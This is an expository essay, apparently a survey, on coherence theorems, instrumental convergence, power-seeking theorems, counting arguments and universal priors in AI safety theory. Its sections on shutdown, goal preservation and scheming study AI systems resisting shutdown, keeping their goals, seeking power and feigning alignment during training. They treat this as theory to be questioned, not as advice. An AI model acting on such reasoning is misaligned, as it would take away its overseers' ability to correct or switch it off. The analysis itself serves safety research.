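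If there are infinitely many states, an undominated rule may not be a Bayes rule unless the problem meets strong mathematical conditions. Duanmu and Roy restore part of this connection by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than any positive real number.

Thornley's main objection applies even in the finite case. The theorem starts with the numbers in the farmer's table. If she had a preferential gap between two of the harvests, she could not fill it in, and the theorem would not apply to her. It supplies the probabilities, but the utilities are an input. The probabilities need not be in the farmer's head, either. As jessicata also pointed out, an undominated outcome can be rationalised as maximising something even if a quite different procedure produced it. (The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses the theorem for another purpose, in connection with the free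 energy principle.)

Yudkowsky replied to Thornley that money pumps could supply the missing assumptions. A trader can exploit anyone with circular preferences, and if someone has no preference between two goods, the trader can swap the goods in whichever direction helps the pump. Thornley answered that his refusal policy blocks such pumps. Shah thought the dispute was partly about wording, since an English summary of a theorem always leaves out some assumptions. He agreed that no theorem derives expected utility maximisation from avoiding dominated strategies alone.

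### Agents that complete their own preferences

John Wentworth once used incomplete preferences as a counterexample. He imagined an agent that keeps whichever of two pizzas it already has. He modelled such agents as committees whose members can each veto a trade. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, later changed Wentworth's mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that such a committee would do better by completing its preferences.

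In one example, John and David share a pizza and swap it only if both like the new one better. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy. David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John will veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David will veto one from anchovy to pepperoni. If nobody offers a direct swap from mushroom to pepperoni, they can get stuck with mushroom although both prefer pepperoni.

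Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each agrees to give up his veto with a certain probability. They choose the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. They then sometimes get pepperoni when they would have got mushroom, which is better for both. Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any system that prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third, as with the egg, the egg with a dollar, and the album. They conclude that such a system has an incentive to complete its preferences. A utility function already represents a system that has no gaps of this kind.

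Wentworth and Lorell list several problems with the argument. It requires John and David to agree about which offers are likely. It also assumes that they ignore the future when they trade but think about it when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this combination could be realistic if a far-sighted designer, or a training process, shapes a system that trades without looking ahead.

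Thornley replied that a committee that looks ahead doesn't need a contract. It can follow the rule of never making a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good for every member and better for one. If John and David know that an offer of pepperoni will follow, they accept the anchovy. Wentworth objected that real agents rarely know which offers they will get. Thornley answered that such agents can treat an uncertain future as a lottery and compare it with their other options in the usual way.

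For agents that cannot look ahead, Thornley argues that completing their preferences helps only if their designer expects some situations more than others. Suppose an agent has to choose between the egg and the album. Half the time, choosing the egg means missing a later chance to get a better egg, and half the time choosing the album means missing a better album. If the agent chooses the egg with probability p, its chance of following a dominated strategy is

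$$0.5p+0.5(1-p)=0.5$$

whatever p is, so giving it a fixed preference doesn't help.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) formally proved Thornley's side of the argument. Petersen's agents choose among the plans they currently find acceptable, excluding any that is worse than a plan they could have chosen earlier. If they reason backwards from the end, they never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when chance affects what happens. So avoiding sure losses does not require complete preferences.

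The remaining worry is that a long series of choices will gradually fill the gaps in the agent's preferences. Petersen likens the agent to a mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but it could just as well have gone to the water. If the agent meets options it had never considered, its earlier choices can restrict its later ones, though Petersen proves limits on how much.

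Wentworth was not persuaded. He thinks the agent chooses a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so the gaps disappear at once instead of gradually. The disagreement matters because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to build AI systems that let people shut them down. Wentworth thinks a gap doesn't help a system's operators if the system might have picked a plan that allows shutdown but actually picked one that prevents it.

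### The toy coherence theorem

Wentworth and Lorell's toy coherence theorem of 2024, in which the agent values only the final state of a world without chance, does without trades or traders. Working backwards from the end, the value of being in state S at time t is the value of the best state the agent can reach next:

$$V(S,t)=\max_{S'\text{ reachable from }S}V(S',t+1)$$

Suppose a robot can go to any of three rooms, A, B and C, on its last move, but always stays where it is. As in the two-room example, it chooses each room over the others when it is already there, so staying put is optimal only if all three are worth the same. If the robot instead moves from C to A, but still stays put in A and B, then A and B must still be worth the same, but C can be worth less. This second policy is optimal for a robot whose goal is to avoid C.

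The theorem generalises this. If a policy's contradictory choices link all the final states, directly or through a chain, the policy is optimal only for values that treat all final states alike. Otherwise, it is also optimal for some values that don't. An earlier choice counts as a choice of the final state it leads to. So if two doors lead to different rooms with no way back, going through different doors on different occasions can be contradictory long before the agent reaches a final state.

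Wentworth and Lorell take this to answer the objection that nobody will money-pump an AI system, since ordinary choices can be inconsistent with no trader involved. They also expect the result to extend to nearly optimal policies, for which contradictory choices would imply nearly equal values. They compare coherence to the physics of electric fields. Any field could come from some arrangement of charges, but only certain fields are possible in a region without charges. Similarly, the theorem restricts what an agent does before the final time because the agent cares only about what happens then. If earlier steps can also be rewarded, any policy is again optimal for some choice of rewards.

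The proof fails if the agent is uncertain about its current state, and it doesn't derive any probabilities. It also doesn't settle the argument about preferential gaps. If the robot ranks the three rooms and they don't all tie, some other policy does at least as well as staying put from every room and better from at least one. But if it has a preferential gap between every pair of rooms, it loses nothing by staying put. The theorem assumes values for the final states, so it can't show that a system must have them.

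### A general version and a counterexample

*Let's look for coherence theorems*, a reply to Thornley, tries to state the general claim precisely enough to prove or refute. It considers a game in which a single player makes a series of moves without knowing some hidden state. The outcomes are only partly ordered, so the player may be unable to compare some of them. The conjecture is that every strategy either maximises expected utility, for some probabilities and some utility function that respects the ordering, or is dominated by another strategy.

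The conjecture is false. Suppose someone has secretly chosen a whole number. You may refuse to play, or you may name a number. You lose if you name the chosen number and win otherwise. Winning is better than not playing, which is better than losing. No other strategy dominates refusing to play, because any number you name might be the chosen one.

But refusing cannot maximise expected utility. If the probabilities of infinitely many numbers add up to 1, some of them must be arbitrarily small. So however bad losing is, you can name a number unlikely enough to make the bet worth taking. If losing is a million times as bad as winning is good, for example, any number with a probability below one in 1,000,001 will do.

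The post suggests that the conjecture holds for single-turn games, by the complete class theorem. The conjecture needs some restriction on the number of hidden states there too, because you can play the hidden-number game in one turn. The post leaves open whether the conjecture holds for games with a fixed maximum length. One commenter thought the standard was too lenient, since a player can refuse every good bet for fear of losing and still not be following a dominated strategy. Another expected undominated strategies to look more like utility maximisation as the environment becomes richer, but nobody in the discussion proved this.

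### What the results assume about values

The fruit pump assumes that the shopper cares only about the fruit and money she has at the end. If she enjoys trading, or wants a banana at noon and a cherry at one o'clock, she gets something she values for her three cents. The complete class theorem assumes that she can put a number on the result of each action in each state. In the pizza example, John and David each start with a utility function, and the contract only combines the two functions. Petersen's agents may have gaps in their preferences, but not cycles.

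Whether Thornley's agent maximises utility also depends on which outcomes we assign utilities to. No utility function over the egg, the album and the dollar represents the agent. But by Shah's construction, any particular rule it uses to choose among them maximises some utility function over whole histories, for instance one that gives higher utility to histories in which the agent refuses any option worse than one it has already turned down.

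Yudkowsky objected that a rock also avoids dominated strategies, because it wants nothing, and asked for an example of something powerful that is incoherent but undominated. Thornley replied that we can represent a rock as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete, and that an agent with gaps in its preferences could be arbitrarily powerful. Shah thinks there are plausible arguments that AI systems will be goal-directed, but he doesn't count coherence arguments among them.

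## Whether most goals lead to power-seeking

Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if an AI system has goals, we can predict some of its behaviour without knowing what they are, because certain things help with almost any goal. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to calculate digits of π will both achieve more if nobody switches them off. Bostrom called this *instrumental convergence*. His list of things useful for most goals includes survival, keeping one's current goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources, and later writers added power. He also held that an intelligent agent could have almost any goal, so we can't count on its goals matching ours. Together, these claims led him to fear that building a superintelligence would, by default, end in catastrophe.

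Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis: that resources, technology and so on would be useful to most agents that had them, and that most agents will pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow is unlikely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Gallow calls the slide from one claim to the other a motte and bailey. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents have several goals at once, which is why people who could use more money don't usually rob banks. Thorstad thinks the argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that even the claim about usefulness needs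 some account of what it is to promote a goal.

All these claims are about "most" goals or "most" agents. To give the word a meaning, we have to say what the possible goals are and how to count or weight them.

### The shutdown example

Suppose a robot can either let a worker switch it off or stay on and end up in one of three rooms. Its utility depends only on which of these four end states it reaches, and we draw the four utilities independently from the same continuous distribution. Each end state is equally likely to be the best, so shutdown is best with probability 1/4. The robot will probably stay on, even though it is as likely to prefer shutdown to any particular room as to prefer that room to shutdown.

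We can also get this result by counting. If a goal assigns four different utilities to the end states, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 ways to distribute these numbers among the states. Shutdown gets the highest utility in six of them.

Now suppose utility depends instead on the robot's sequence of actions. The robot can comply by driving to its dock, stopping where it is or handing over its battery, and it can stay on by going to any of the three rooms. If we draw a utility independently for each of these six sequences, the probability that shutdown is best rises to 1/2, because three of the six involve complying.

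In general, if there are m outcomes in which the robot is off and n in which it is on, the probability is

$$P(\text{shutdown is best})=\frac{m}{m+n}$$

| What utility is assigned to | Off | On | Chance that shutdown is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| End states | 1 | 3 | 1/4 |
| Action sequences | 3 | 3 | 1/2 |
| End states, with nine ways of being off | 9 | 3 | 3/4 |

The last row is a small version of a case that Thorstad calls Dreamland. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The robot can move between these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, the reasoning that implied resistance to shutdown now implies that most agents will go to Dreamland and stay there. Someone might object that a sensible agent would value all these states equally because they are much the same. Thorstad agrees, but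 points out that this gives up the method of counting states. The objection also applies to the rooms. If the robot doesn't care which room it ends up in, there are only two utilities to draw, and the chance that shutdown is best is 1/2.

The robot and its switch are the same in every row of the table, but the outcome domain varies, so the domain is one part of the added premise. The other part is the distribution. Suppose the designers succeed half the time in giving the robot a bonus for shutdown that outweighs everything else. With four end states, the chance that shutdown is best is then 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4, or 5/8.

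### The power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2019) generalises the case in which utility depends on states. Its theorems concern an agent in an environment with finitely many states. The agent always knows its current state, receives a reward that depends only on that state, and follows an optimal policy for its reward function.

Turner and colleagues take a reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states, as we did with 10, 3, 2 and 1. They call an action optimal "for most" reward functions if, whichever function we start with, at least as many reassignments make it better than the alternative as make it worse. They therefore don't pick a single distribution over goals.

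The theorems also need a symmetry in the environment. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and each choice leads to states that it can't reach any other way. The right contains a copy of the left if swapping the labels of some states turns everything the agent could do on the left into something it could do on the right. In that case, going right is optimal for most reward functions, however much the agent discounts the future. The proof uses the swap to pair each reward function that favours going left with one that favours going right.

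Few environments are so symmetrical. The result about shutdown applies more widely, but it assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so that only the states it ends up in matter. If there are at least two other states it could stay in for ever, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid being switched off, since an agent that is off can't reach those states. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, keeping its rules but ignoring its score, and conclude that for most reward functions Pac-Man should avoid running straight into a ghost.

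In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed that extra symmetries strengthen the tendency to seek power. In a toy environment like the shutdown example, at least three-quarters of the reassignments of any reward function favour avoiding shutdown. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately. They also extended the theory from optimal agents to many other decision procedures.

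One might suspect that these results are true by definition, because "power" just means whatever helps an agent get its way. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here V* is the total reward that the best policy earns starting from s, γ is the discount rate, and the average is over reward functions R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s, and the fraction keeps the total finite. On this definition, seeking power can be a mistake for most goals. In one of the paper's examples, going north leaves an agent three possible end states, while going north-east leads more directly to two of the three. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the state to the north has more power (3/4 against 2/3). But the best end state is one of those two with probability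 2/3, and then going north is a detour.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real systems rarely follow optimal policies and often can't observe their whole environment. Their definition of "most" also gives every reassignment of rewards equal weight, although they note that designers make some more likely than others by trying to specify good rewards. They say they haven't proved that superintelligent systems would seek power. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) went further and predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent system an incentive to take over the world. The theorems don't establish this, because we can't infer from a result about avoiding one shutdown state how many resources an agent would take, or from whom.

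Thorstad's main objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on reassignments of them. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been one. If we add blackmail and murder as options, most reassignments favour a crime, yet Thorstad is no more likely to commit one. The theorems don't model how agents acquire their values. To predict that a trained system won't accept shutdown, we need the further premise that training doesn't strongly favour the reassignments in which it does. Thorstad thinks a capable system trained on reasonably good data would learn to accept shutdown, but this claim also needs evidence.

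*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly concludes that substantial extra assumptions are needed to infer from the usefulness of self-preservation that systems will be catastrophically difficult to shut down. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats instrumental convergence as a conditional thesis. According to the paper, the safety concern remains despite such criticisms, but they change what researchers have to show empirically.

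### Gallow's random desires

Gallow grants Bostrom that a superintelligent agent, Sia, might want anything, and asks what she would probably do if her desires were drawn at random. In this draw, every possible world has the same expected utility, each world's utility is distributed symmetrically about that value, and the utilities are independent. A world includes Sia's own choice, so she can care about what she does as well as what results. Gallow thinks Bostrom's argument should count outcomes this way. If Sia's aim is to calculate digits of π, we shouldn't rule out in advance that she would rather keep calculating than stop to disempower humanity.

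In a single decision between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. The probability in the shutdown example is 1/4 rather than 1/2 because the robot compares being off with the best of three rooms that it can choose between later. Gallow likewise finds that Sia is biased towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when she takes one. If there are ten prizes and her utilities for them are independent draws from one distribution, the first is her favourite only one time in ten, so she will probably wait.

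This bias differs from a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. A Sia with random desires who makes a plan at the start and sticks to it will probably play at least once, because so many of the plans begin with playing.

She is also biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she will later choose between two prizes, and could change her desires beforehand so that she is certain to pick the first one. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever of two outcomes she likes better, while changing them gives her a single third outcome, the first prize with changed desires. If the utilities of these three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, she prefers to keep her desires two times out of three. *A Timing Problem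 for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

The third bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of a gamble is an average of several random utilities, so it is rarely very high or very low. If utilities are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of an act's expected utility is

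$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P(W)^2}$$

where P(W) is the probability that the act leads to world W. This is σ for an act with a certain result and about 0.71σ for a coin toss between two worlds. Given three or more options, the act with the certain result is more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst. Gallow doubts that this favours the items on Bostrom's list. Sia may not know what she would choose after enhancing her own mind, for example, so doing so could leave more to chance.

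Gallow concludes that the biases support Bostrom's fear weakly at best, because an act may be improbable even when there is a bias towards it. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either. Gallow replied to critics that the natural place to disagree was the distribution over desires, and asked which distribution they would use instead.

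### Tarsney's rankings of power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes less about the distribution of goals. He assumes that reassigning utilities among outcomes leaves a goal's probability unchanged, that the distribution doesn't rule out any range of utility functions, and that the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. The utilities need not be independent. Tarsney also assumes that the agent maximises the expected utility of a final outcome, but doubts that arguments about sure losses justify this assumption.

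Tarsney measures power by the lotteries over outcomes that an agent could bring about. If one option makes available every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney admits that these proofs are elementary, but thinks they support some of Bostrom's claims. For example, a surviving agent can usually bring about whatever would have happened after its death by doing nothing, so survival leaves it with at least as many lotteries as death would.

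This argument about survival also depends on the outcome domain. If the outcomes include whether the agent is switched off, staying on and doing nothing leads to a different outcome from accepting shutdown.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option includes everything the other offers. Tarsney extends the comparison by allowing outcomes to swap places, as Turner and colleagues do, but proves that no notion of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. The expected utilities are:

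| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Content with anything except one outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| Content with only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A random agent's likely choice depends on whether such agents tend to be easy or hard to please, which Tarsney's conditions don't determine.

The results predict more if an agent has a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser can do better than that, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. The results predict much less in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people face rivals and seeking power has downsides. One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. For example, if several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Tarsney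 doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid assuming a distribution over goals. It treats the possibility of human override as a disadvantage to an agent, and derives the direction of the resulting incentive from premises about persistence. Those premises serve the same purpose as the distribution in the other arguments. The paper concedes that the direction of an incentive, without its size, isn't enough to make a prediction.

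### Counting possible schemers

A *scheming* AI system pretends to share its developers' aims during training so that it can gain power later. In a 2023 report, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discussed an argument for expecting this. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) presents the argument as saying that schemers can have a wide variety of goals, while non-schemers must by definition have benign motives. On this argument, there are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers, so training will probably produce a schemer.

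Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn. Of the settings of a large network that fit the training data, far more produce nonsense on new data than generalise, yet trained networks usually generalise. As with Wilson's penalised polynomial, the fitting procedure isn't a random draw from everything that fits. Belrose and Pope also reject the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them.

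*Counting arguments in AI safety* uses Bertrand's paradox to show the problem with this principle. In the paradox, an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and a random chord (a straight line) connects two points on the circle. The problem is to find how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

- If we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3.
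- If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, it is 1/2.
- If we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, it is 1/4.

Each method treats some quantity as uniformly random, and the question doesn't determine which to use. Similarly, the share of AI systems with dangerous goals depends on whether we count goals, descriptions of goals or settings of a network.

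Defenders of counting arguments have replied to these objections. Carlsmith distinguishes a strict version of the argument, which compares the numbers of schemers and non-schemers, from a looser one that he takes more seriously. On the looser version, so many goals would lead to scheming that we should give scheming substantial probability unless we have a reason to think training avoids it. This requires a judgement about training, but not a uniform distribution. Others answer the comparison with overfitting by saying that researchers had to discover how to prevent overfitting, and that nobody yet knows how to prevent scheming.

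A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* argued that friendly goals are rare under almost any way of counting, such as weighting goals by the length of the programs that encode them, and that making them common would require building a lot of specific information into the distribution over goals. The post's author replied that only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks this evidence is weaker the less the way of counting resembles how developers train systems. Training adds specific information, so it could reliably produce friendly goals even if the commenter is right that they are rare.

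A counting argument can also support the opposite conclusion. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) considers a system that only makes predictions. To carry out a difficult harmful plan, it would have to give false answers that fit together across many queries. Very few randomly initialised predictors would do this, so a dangerous one is unlikely if training does not concentrate probability on those few. The paper states this premise as a separate step. The argument for scheming needs a similar premise, that training does not concentrate probability on the few systems with benign motives.

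## What theorems about universal learning establish

Counting arguments about an AI system's goals depend on how we weight the possible goals. Predicting from data also requires weighting possible patterns. After 0101010101, the next digits could be 01, 11, or anything else, since for every continuation there is a computer program that prints it. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a *universal prior*, which gives some probability to every pattern that a program can produce and favours patterns with short programs.

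### The universal prior

To define the prior, we choose a *reference machine* U, a computer that can run any program, and feed it random bits as its program. The prior probability of a sequence x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

$$M_U(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-|p|}$$

Here |p| is the length of program p in bits, and the sum leaves out programs that only add unused bits to a shorter one. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. The length of the shortest program for a pattern is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, and the pattern's weight is roughly 2⁻ᴷ.

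Some computable pattern fits any finite set of data, just as some polynomial fits any finite set of points, so the claim that such a pattern exists rules out no such data. The claim gains content from the weights that a prior gives to different patterns. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if a deterministic program generates the data, the number of mistakes made by a predictor using the universal prior is at most a fixed multiple of the pattern's complexity.

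The weights depend on the reference machine. The *invariance theorem* limits how much they can differ. For any two reference machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c$$

This is because V can run any of U's programs through an interpreter, which adds a fixed number of bits, and U can do the same for V's.

A modest constant can still change the odds enormously. Suppose two hypotheses, A and B, have equally long programs on U, so that the prior odds are even. On V, the program for B is 100 bits longer. The prior odds on V are then 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of A, or about 10³⁰ to 1, although 100 bits is only enough to store about twelve characters of ordinary text. If B correctly predicts a series of binary digits, and A gives each digit a probability of one half, it takes 100 digits to bring the odds back to even.

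A hundred extra digits hardly matter to somebody predicting a long stream of data. But when there are few relevant observations, as with the goals of an AI system nobody has built, the choice of machine can determine the answer. Weighting goals by the length of their programs, as one defender of counting arguments suggested, therefore requires a reason to prefer one machine to another.

### AIXI and Legg–Hutter intelligence

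Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's idea from prediction to action. His theoretical agent, AIXI, starts with a universal prior over all computable environments it might be in, updates on what it observes, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer program can implement AIXI exactly.

Shane Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients to measure intelligence, which they understood as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The intelligence of a policy π is

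$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

where V is the total reward, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1, that the policy can expect in environment ν. AIXI is by definition the policy with the highest score, provided that the agent and the measure use the same reference machine.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy dominates it across all computable environments. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, even that of a robot that only twitches. For any policy and any rival, there is a history after which they act differently. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that takes the original policy's action, and nothing to one that doesn't. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't dominate the original. The proof resembles Shah's construction,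 but it tailors the environment, rather than the utility function, to the policy.

AIXI's other claim to optimality, its top score for intelligence, depends on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter show this with what they call a dogmatic prior. Take a simple policy such as "do nothing", and imagine an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but gives it zero reward for ever once it does anything else. The dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and multiplies the ordinary universal prior by ε/2, where ε is a small number. As long as the agent does nothing, both make the same predictions, so its observations never change their relative weights. If it acts, it can expect at most

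$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}<\varepsilon$$

So AIXI does nothing for as long as it expects doing nothing to earn more than ε. A predictor with a bad prior will observe its errors and correct them, but this agent never makes the observation that would correct its prior.

This prior is still universal because it gives every computable environment a positive weight. It also doesn't require a very different machine. By Leike and Hutter's bound, the bad machine needs only 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs if ε is 0.001. For the ordinary machine to run the bad machine's programs, the interpreter has to include a description of the policy, which is short if the policy is "do nothing".

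Leike and Hutter conclude that a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that is right only a third of the time, which is worse than guessing, in a task that rewards it for each digit it predicts correctly. They also conclude that this agent's intelligence can be arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure based on an ordinary machine, and that a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if we choose the measure to suit it.

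Allowing only natural reference machines would rule out Leike and Hutter's, which they agree are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but proved that the weights never converge. We could require a machine to have a short interpreter on some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard. Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. A modified agent that does so eventually earns close to the best possible average reward whatever its prior, but it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

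### Universal approximation and no free lunch

People also call neural networks universal. According to the universal approximation theorem, a network with a single hidden layer can match any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like, if the layer is wide enough and the network has suitable *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Hutter states in *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory* that when a network's units apply a continuous function to their inputs, the theorem holds exactly when that function is not a polynomial.

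The simplest version of the proof approximates a function with a staircase. Sutherland (2025), in *Universal Approximation*, considers a function of one input between 0 and 1 whose slope is never steeper than M. Each unit in the network adds a step when the input passes some threshold. To keep the error below ε, the network needs about M/ε units, or 200 when M is 2 and ε is 0.01. With more inputs, blocks replace the steps. Dividing each input into ten intervals gives 1,000 blocks for three inputs and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred. No proof can avoid this exponential growth for arbitrary continuous functions.

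The theorem establishes that suitable weights exist but doesn't provide a way to find them from data. Finding the best weights is computationally intractable in general, even for a network with one unit. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a network that fits its training data will do well on new data. Hutter notes that a hidden layer with as many units as there are data points can fit them all exactly, which is the same result as for polynomials. Sutherland points out that decision trees, which classify things by asking a series of questions, are just as universal, though people seldom claim that decision trees can do anything.

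The *no-free-lunch theorem* shows why universality isn't enough for learning. A commenter on *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, an essay on what neural networks can represent, states it as the claim that any two optimisation algorithms do equally well on average over all possible problems. We can check a version for learning by hand. Suppose a rule classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous by three yes-or-no features. There are eight kinds of mushroom and 256 possible rules. A learner sees the correct answer for seven kinds and has to guess the eighth. Exactly two of the rules fit what it has seen, and they disagree about the eighth kind. So if every rule is equally likely, every learner is right half the time, including one that has been deliberately designed to learn badly. (A separate no-free-lunch result concerns inferring people's preferences from their behaviour.)

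The usual reply is that real problems are not a random sample of possible ones. Treating all rules as equally likely is itself a choice of prior, and a poor one. There are so few short programs that fewer than one sequence in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, yet ordinary software routinely shortens text and photographs by far more. *Approximation is expensive* adds that many real tasks break down into smaller steps. Someone who can add two numbers can add a thousand without memorising the answer to every sum. A learner that favours such structure will do better than chance in our world, but worse on problems that lack it.

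### The argument that powerful AI will resemble AIXI

*Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) notes that Solomonoff's theory and AIXI have influenced attempts to predict how machines more intelligent than humans would behave, especially in AI safety. According to one such line of reasoning, AIXI is the ideal that more capable systems approach, so we can learn what powerful AI will be like by studying AIXI.

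The claim that a powerful system will behave like AIXI with some universal prior excludes very little. Leike and Hutter prove that when an agent cares about only a finite number of steps, every policy is one that AIXI would follow under some universal prior. This includes the policy of a robot that obeys its off switch and the policy of a robot that resists it. To predict resistance, we need a premise about which prior the system will get from training.

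AIXI maximises reward because Hutter defined it that way. Someone who compares powerful AI systems to AIXI and concludes that those systems will pursue reward has assumed the conclusion, and needs evidence from the systems themselves.

Limits on computation weaken the comparison further. AIXI considers every computable environment using unlimited computation, whereas a real system has to take shortcuts, and we can't tell which ones from the theorems about AIXI. A system can also score well without reasoning as AIXI does. Leike and Hutter point out that a table listing AIXI's responses for the first k steps, with arbitrary actions after that, can score almost as well as AIXI if k is large enough.

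### The argument that deep learning searches over programs

Furman proposes that deep learning works because it searches for simple programs that explain the data, roughly as Solomonoff's method does, but with a feasible amount of computation. Furman uses "program" to mean a solution composed of simple pieces, each of which depends on only a few inputs. Every network's architecture trivially has this form, so the claim is about what the network learns in training.

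A striking example is a small network that learned to add numbers in clock arithmetic, where the count returns to 0 after 112. It trained on about 30 per cent of the possible pairs, which it soon memorised, but it did no better than chance on the rest. As training continued, its accuracy on the rest rose to almost perfect within a few thousand steps. Researchers who examined the weights found that the network had placed the numbers around a circle and was adding their angles.

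Memorising and adding angles fit the training data equally well, and the network could represent both, so universality can't explain why it moved from one to the other. Something about training favoured the method that worked on new pairs. Furman suggests a bias towards simplicity, and the argument depends mostly on this added premise.

Theorists have begun to study where such a bias might come from. Fink (2026) proves in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* that adding layers to a certain kind of machine brings its output distribution closer to the one given by short programs, until the outputs collapse to "true" and "false". *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* sketches a more general argument, which assumes that the network can roughly imitate a universal computer with limited computing power.

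Furman contrasts neural networks with decision trees, which search a much narrower class of solutions. Both are universal by Sutherland's standard, so the relevant difference is how large each must be to represent a given function. A network can carry out any yes-or-no computation of T steps with a number of units that grows no faster than T². A decision tree needs 2ⁿ branches to check whether an even number of its n inputs are "yes", but a network can do this with a number of units roughly proportional to n. This result about efficient representation is more informative than the universal approximation theorem. But *Approximation is expensive* describes functions that deep networks can represent compactly but don't learn in practice.

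An obvious objection is that most networks look messy inside. Furman replies that a microprocessor would also look messy to neuroscientists who examined it one transistor at a time, although it certainly runs programs. This is a fair point about the limits of current methods, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because finding tidy structure would support it while finding messy structure wouldn't count against it. Furman accepts that the clear examples may be exceptions and also looks for indirect evidence, such as how networks perform on problems with very many inputs.

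### The argument that the brain is a universal learning machine

People learn chess, calculus and computer programming, none of which existed while the human brain was evolving. Some conclude that the brain is a universal learning machine, with little built in beyond a general method of learning. If so, engineers who found the method could supply the data and get a mind as capable as ours.

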